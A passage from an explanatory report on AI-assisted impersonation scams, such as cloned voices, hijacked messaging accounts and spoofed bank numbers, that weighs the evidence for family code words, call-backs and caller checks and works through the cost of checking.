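The Malwarebytes report gives 18 per cent, but the company's press release (Malwarebytes, 2026) gives 13 per cent for what appears to be the same question in the same survey. The company doesn't explain the difference or publish separate figures for the US and the UK. It does report that people in the German-speaking countries take nearly all protective steps less often than Americans and Britons, so the share in the US and UK is probably a little higher than the combined figure, whichever figure is right.

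The differences between countries may come partly from the survey questions. RBC asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I have a code word among family members to protect ourselves from impersonation scams", in a long list of statements about fraud. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements like this, especially if they describe sensible behaviour. BNZ presented code words as one of several ways people had responded to AI scams, so its 7 per cent might leave out families that had chosen a word years earlier for school pick-ups.

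Worry alone doesn't seem to lead people to choose a code word. In Ontario, 62 per cent of RBC's respondents felt more vulnerable to scams than a year earlier, and 24 per cent had a code word. In Quebec, 45 per cent felt more vulnerable, but 35 per cent had a code word. Atlantic Canada had the lowest share with a code word, at 16 per cent, although 53 per cent felt more vulnerable.

CommBank found that 74 per cent of Australians thought they should set up a safe word, but only 20 per cent had. One obstacle may be that a family has to talk about scams before agreeing on a word, and 67 per cent had never discussed AI-generated scams with relatives or friends.

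These figures don't measure how many people could remember their word during a frightening call, or whether their relatives would give the same one.

### Whether code words prevent losses

No published trial appears to have tested whether code words reduce losses to fraud. No study seems to have directly tested how well families remember their words after several months, or how often they ask for them under pressure. The case for code words rests on reasoning, anecdotes and small studies that are only indirectly relevant.

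In Oommen and Sharma's interviews, one participant described scammers using AI-generated voices to fake family emergencies and target older people she knew. After a neighbour lost $15,000, the participant's family agreed on code words. This anecdote shows why a family might adopt them, but the study doesn't report that the words ever stopped a fraud.

Participants in the simulated scam calls with cloned voices favoured code words, but the researchers didn't test whether one would have worked. In the experiment with fake journalists on Signal, some people trusted an impostor despite a failed check, which gives some reason to doubt that a code word would stop a scam. A criminal could likewise plausibly explain not knowing the code word by sobbing, "I can't remember, Mum, I'm so scared."

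To stop a fraud, a code word has to succeed at several stages:

P(stops the fraud) = P(family has a word) × P(victim asks, if there is a word) × P(victim refuses to pay, if the answer is wrong)

Suppose that 20 per cent of families have a word, half of those remember to ask for it, and 80 per cent of those who ask refuse to pay after a wrong answer. The word would then stop 8 per cent of attempts by criminals who don't know it. Surveys estimate only the first of these numbers. Stopping more than 20 per cent of attempts would require more families to choose a word, even if everyone who had one asked for it and refused to pay without it.

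Fraud statistics are unlikely to settle the question either. Starling Bank quotes a 2024 survey in which 28 per cent of Britons believed that an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, but it says its own customers have not reported AI voice cloning as a problem. Many of the 28 per cent may have been wrong about the voice, or lost no money and told nobody. Either way, without recorded cases, the bank can't show that its campaign for safe phrases has reduced these scams.

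A randomised trial could provide much better evidence. Researchers could ask half of a group of volunteer families to agree on a code word and give the other half only general scam advice. Some months later, they would call each family unannounced in a relative's cloned voice. They would also need some genuine calls from relatives, to see how often families turned away the real person because somebody had forgotten the word.

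Such a trial could be fairly small. About 80 families in each group would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if 40 per cent of the families with general advice agreed to pay and a code word cut this to 20 per cent. Detecting a smaller effect would require more families. The calls would upset some people, so volunteers would have to agree in advance to receive one at an unknown time. Expecting a call might make them more alert than a real victim.

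## Choosing the checks for a given message

A mother who receives "Mum, new number, can you pay this today?" has no time to try every check, and she would learn nothing about this message from most of them. In the table, "stops" means a check exposes the attack if the recipient does the check properly and acts on the result, and "helps" means it exposes the attack in some cases.

| Attack | Content tests | Signatures and contact keys | Caller and sender checks | Call-back | Code word |
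|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number | Does nothing: honest people use AI too | Does nothing: no earlier key to compare | Does nothing: the number is real | Stops: the real person denies it | Stops: the criminal doesn't know it |
| Spoofed number | Does nothing: the forgery is in the number | Does nothing: ordinary calls and texts carry no key | Helps: networks catch some forgeries | Stops: the call reaches the number's real holder | Stops: the criminal doesn't know it |
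| Account takeover | Does nothing: he can type the message himself | Helps: the key sometimes changes | Does nothing: the account is genuine | Stops, if made outside the account | Stops, unless the word is in old chats |
| Cloned voice | Helps: a detector may flag it | Does nothing: a key identifies a device, not a voice | Does nothing: they test the number | Stops: the real person answers | Stops: copying a voice doesn't reveal the word |
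| Real person under pressure or deception | Does nothing: the words are real | Does nothing: the key is real | Does nothing: the number is real | Helps, if the recipient asks what the money is for | Does nothing: the real person knows it |

If a criminal combines two attacks, detecting either one is enough to stop the deception. For example, a call with a cloned voice and a forged number fails if the phone company detects the forged number, even if nobody has tested the voice.

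*How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes a more precise caller check that Google began to roll out in June. When the daughter calls, her phone also sends her mother's phone a silent confirmation over an encrypted data channel. If the confirmation is missing, the mother's phone contacts the daughter's phone and shows a warning if that phone isn't making a call. Both women need Google's phone app on a recent Android phone, so the feature doesn't work for many families.

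### A 12-word text from a new number

Suppose the text is "Mum, my phone broke, this is my new number, please pay today."

1. Skip the AI detectors. Twelve words is about a quarter of Pangram's minimum, and some detectors fail badly even at 50. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), the share of AI texts that the detector Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72 to 32 per cent when the texts were only 50 words long. Another detector, RADAR, flagged 61 per cent of human texts of that length. Janga and Zhan recommend that nobody base a decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.
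2. Disregard a green tick in the app or a "verified" label on the number. Both can be correct, because the criminal owns the number.
3. Ring the daughter's old number. If she answers and knows nothing about the text, it is a fraud, and there is nothing left to check.
4. If she doesn't answer, ring a flatmate or colleague who can speak to her in person.
5. If that fails too, ask the sender to ring and say the family code word.

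If the daughter confirms the request, the mother can stop checking once she knows what the bill is for and the explanation makes sense. If the mother can't reach anyone and the sender can't give the word, she should stop checking and not pay.

### An eight-second voice note from a friend's account

In July 2026, Hong Kong police described a man who had received WhatsApp voice notes from his father's real account, which criminals had stolen. The criminals asked for HK$1 million to pass on to a friend, in a voice so much like his father's that he paid. He then sent another HK$2 million and kept paying until his savings were gone. He lost more than HK$10 million (about $1.3 million) and learned of the fraud only when police contacted him, according to a Chinese-language report by the news agency 香港中通社, *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’* attributes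 the voice to AI, but according to the news agency, police said only that criminals may use AI to fake a voice.

Someone who receives such a note from a friend can expect these results:

- A speech detector has plenty to work with in eight seconds. A warning is a good reason not to pay. A pass means little, and the criminal may even have reused a real voice note from an old chat.
- The contact key may have changed, but the lack of a notice proves nothing.
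- Phone companies' checks don't apply, because the note didn't travel as a call or an SMS.
- A call to the friend's ordinary number should reach the friend, who can also say the code word if the two have one.

Checking with mutual friends is also quick, and it can provide evidence because a criminal who has hijacked an account often sends the same request to many people. After an accounts assistant in Singapore opened a compressed file from a supplier she knew, more than 10 of her contacts received requests to lend $1,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Woman's Whatsapp account hacked, sends friends $1,000 loan requests without her knowledge* (2026). If two friends have received the same request, one can warn the rest while the other calls the account's owner.

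A loan request still needs the call, even when the reason given is plausible. AsiaOne's *Scammers posing as friends and family hijack WhatsApp accounts to seek loans* (2026) reports that criminals say they have reached a transfer limit, or pose as children who need money for an exchange programme. At least 128 people in Singapore had lost S$249,000 to such requests since September, an average of about S$1,950 each.

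The recipient can stop checking once the friend confirms the request on their usual number and convincingly explains what the money is for.

### A call that shows the bank's number

Forged bank numbers cause losses of about $980 million a year worldwide, according to a Europol estimate quoted in Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave*. A customer who gets a call from such a number can't judge the caller by his voice, since she doesn't know how the bank's staff sound. A criminal therefore doesn't need to clone a voice, and a detector of AI-generated speech would correctly pass his own. The customer also has no contact key to compare and usually no code word.

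Her phone may end a fake call before she has to decide anything. On some phones, Android checks through the bank's app whether the bank is really calling, and hangs up if the bank can't confirm it. It also ends calls that show a number the bank uses only to receive calls. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* explains that the customer must have Android 11 or later and already be signed in to the bank's app. These checks don't cover all banks or calls, so a call that continues may still be fake.

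If the call continues:

1. Hang up. A good grade from the phone company isn't a reason to stay on the line.
2. Ring the number on the back of the card, or use the bank's app to see whether a member of staff was calling.
3. Tell the bank what the caller wanted, even if he gave instructions to keep it secret.

Once the bank has said whether it called, the customer doesn't need to check the number any further. But the caller may already have persuaded her to move money for some other reason, so she should describe the whole conversation to the bank.

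Android has another safeguard for customers who stay on the line. If a customer opens a participating bank's app while sharing her screen on a call with an unsaved number, the phone warns her and makes her wait 30 seconds, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. If she has saved the bank's number and a criminal forges it, she may get no warning, because the warning is for unsaved numbers.

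### A photograph of a car accident

A picture makes a plea for money more frightening, but the picture is the least useful thing to check first. Criminals who pretend to have kidnapped someone alter photos from social media and sometimes send them in messages that soon disappear, so the family has little time to examine them. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) advises people to take a screenshot if they can, and always to try to contact their relative before considering payment. The same steps, in the same order, suit a message with a photo of a crash.

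| Order of action | What the check may return | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ring the daughter's usual number | She is safe, or confirms the accident | After a confirmation, someone may still be deceiving her about the payment |
| 2. If there is no answer, ring someone near her, or the hospital named in the message on a number found independently | Someone has seen her, or the hospital has no such patient | She is at another hospital, or staff won't discuss patients |
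| 3. Ask the sender to ring and say the code word | The right word, a wrong one or an excuse | A real daughter may have forgotten it |
| 4. Compare the picture with the real car and person | The wrong number plate, or a missing scar or tattoo | A careful edit of a real photo has no such mistake |
| 5. Look for a signed record, a watermark and earlier copies, then try an AI detector | An AI tool, an old date or an earlier copy | A genuine photo of a different accident |

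The mother can stop at step 1 if her daughter is safe. If her daughter confirms the accident, the picture no longer matters, and the mother needs to know only whom to pay and why. Steps 4 and 5 are for when nobody can reach the daughter. They can expose a fraud but can't establish that the plea is genuine. A screenshot preserves a disappearing picture for these steps, although it loses any signed record.

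Sometimes the recipient can check the object shown or described in the message. In October 2026, a woman in Michigan said a stranger at a supermarket had shown her a photo of apparent damage to her car, according to CBS News' *AI-generated photo raises questions about possible car scam in West Bloomfield* (2026). Walking over to look at the car would be quicker and more reliable than testing the photo.

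Criminals tell the same story by voice. WSOC-TV's *‘The crying. The theatrics’* (2026) reports that a man got a call about a crash and legal fees in what seemed to be the voice of someone he had raised. He thought the caller sounded "just like him". A voice that matches the picture adds little evidence of who sent the message if the same person could have faked both.

### When two checks share a weakness

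A second check adds protection only if criminals who pass the first still have difficulty passing the second. Suppose that half of all requests of a certain type are fraudulent, that honest senders pass both checks, and that 10 per cent of criminals can pass each one. If passing one check makes it no easier to pass the other, only 1 per cent of criminals pass both, and two passes lower the chance of fraud from 50 to about 1 per cent. If the same 10 per cent of criminals pass both, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent, the same as after one check.

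A contact-key check and a call inside the same app can both fail when an intruder takes over the sender's account. The key check may find nothing wrong, and the call reaches the intruder. Russian intelligence services have taken over individual messaging accounts without breaking the apps' encryption, according to *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), a warning from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, puts the number of accounts in the thousands. Once inside, the intruders could "send messages as the victim", FBI director Kash Patel said, according to Fox News.

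A personal question may fail as well, because the intruders also ask for the recovery key to the victim's message backup. With it, they can read old conversations, including the one about the holiday that a friend might use as a test. The key still works if the victim opens a new account on the same number, unless she generates a new key.

| Two checks | What can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Contact key and a call in the same app | Control of the account, plus a cloned voice |
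| Contact key and a question about the past | Control of the account, if old messages contain the answer |
| Two AI detectors | A picture unlike anything in their training data |
| Contact key and a call to the ordinary number | A stolen phone, or forwarded calls |
| Call to the ordinary number and a code word | Control of the phone line and knowledge of the word |

Even a careful call-back can fail if the person's calls are being forwarded. Storyboard18, an Indian news site, describes criminals who pose as couriers and tell a victim to dial a code that begins with 21, followed by a phone number. This forwards all her incoming calls to the criminal, including those that WhatsApp uses to confirm a login. He can then hijack her account and answer when a friend calls her usual number. A code word would still expose him, as would a call to someone sitting next to her.

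Messages on different channels can also look like independent confirmation when one group of criminals sent them all. At Fideuram, an Italian private bank, fraudsters used WhatsApp messages, emails and a cloned voice to persuade the chairman to transfer money, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). They posed as a bank's chief executive and imitated a lawyer's voice. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that the bank transferred €95 million, of which about €36 million remained unrecovered. Using one of these channels to check another doesn't count as a call-back if the criminals chose them all.

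The chairman believed the request and told the bank's finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). If an employee had called him to confirm the order, he would have confirmed it. To detect the fraud, the employee would have needed to call the person who had supposedly made the original request.

### What a check costs

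Suppose a message that appears to come from a friend asks for $2,000, there is a 5 per cent chance of fraud, and the money could not be recovered. Paying at once has an expected loss of 0.05 × $2,000, or $100. A five-minute call to the friend costs $2.50 if the recipient values her time at $30 an hour. If 2 per cent of criminals could pass as the friend on that call, the expected loss after checking is 0.05 × 0.02 × $2,000, or $2. The call therefore reduces the expected loss by $98 at a cost of $2.50.

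To include the cost of delay, let p be the chance of fraud, L the amount requested, r the share of criminals who pass the check, c the cost of making it, and D the cost of the delay if the request is genuine. The expected costs are:

pay at once = pL

check first = c + prL + (1 − p)D

If delay costs nothing, checking is worthwhile whenever p is above c / ((1 − r)L). Here that threshold is about 0.13 per cent, or 1 in 780, so the recipient should call even if she feels almost sure the message is genuine.

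| Request | Chance of fraud | Cost of acting at once | Cost of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What time is dinner?" | 5% | $0 | $2.50 |
| $2,000, no hurry | 5% | $100 | $4.50 |
| $2,000, delay would cost an honest sender $300 | 5% | $100 | $289.50 |
| The same urgent request from an unknown number | 50% | $1,000 | $172.50 |

The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. Once the friend has confirmed the $2,000 request by phone, the chance of fraud is about 0.1 per cent and the expected loss is about $2.10. A second call is not worthwhile, because the five minutes it would take are worth more than that.

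Even one call to check a harmless message wastes time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people often have good reason to ignore security advice, because everyone has to make the effort but few people become victims. In his example, an attack affects 1 per cent of users a year, and each victim loses 10 hours. Precautions that take every user more than about one second a day would waste more time than the attack. Calling back about each of 50 daily messages would take over four hours. However, Herley was writing about frauds in which banks absorbed almost all the losses, and someone who is tricked into sending $2,000 to a criminal may not get a refund.

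A criminal can send a harmless-looking request for a login code, use the code to hijack the account, and then ask ten of the owner's contacts for $1,000 each. If each contact has a 1 in 20 chance of paying, the contacts' total expected loss is $500.

In a real emergency, delay can cost more than fraud. If the chance of fraud is 5 per cent, paying at once is cheaper when delay would cost an honest sender more than about $100. A five-minute call will rarely cost that much, but several hours of trying to reach someone might. Criminals invent emergencies to prevent checks, though, so the estimated chance of fraud should be much higher for an urgent plea from an unknown number. At 50 per cent, paying at once makes sense only if delay would cost an honest sender more than about $1,955.

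The recipient can also reduce the amount at risk. If the message is as likely to be fake as real, sending $100 for a taxi instead of $2,000 lowers her expected loss from $1,000 to $50. She can also look up the garage or hospital and pay it directly. If her daughter may be injured, she should ring the emergency services before considering a transfer.
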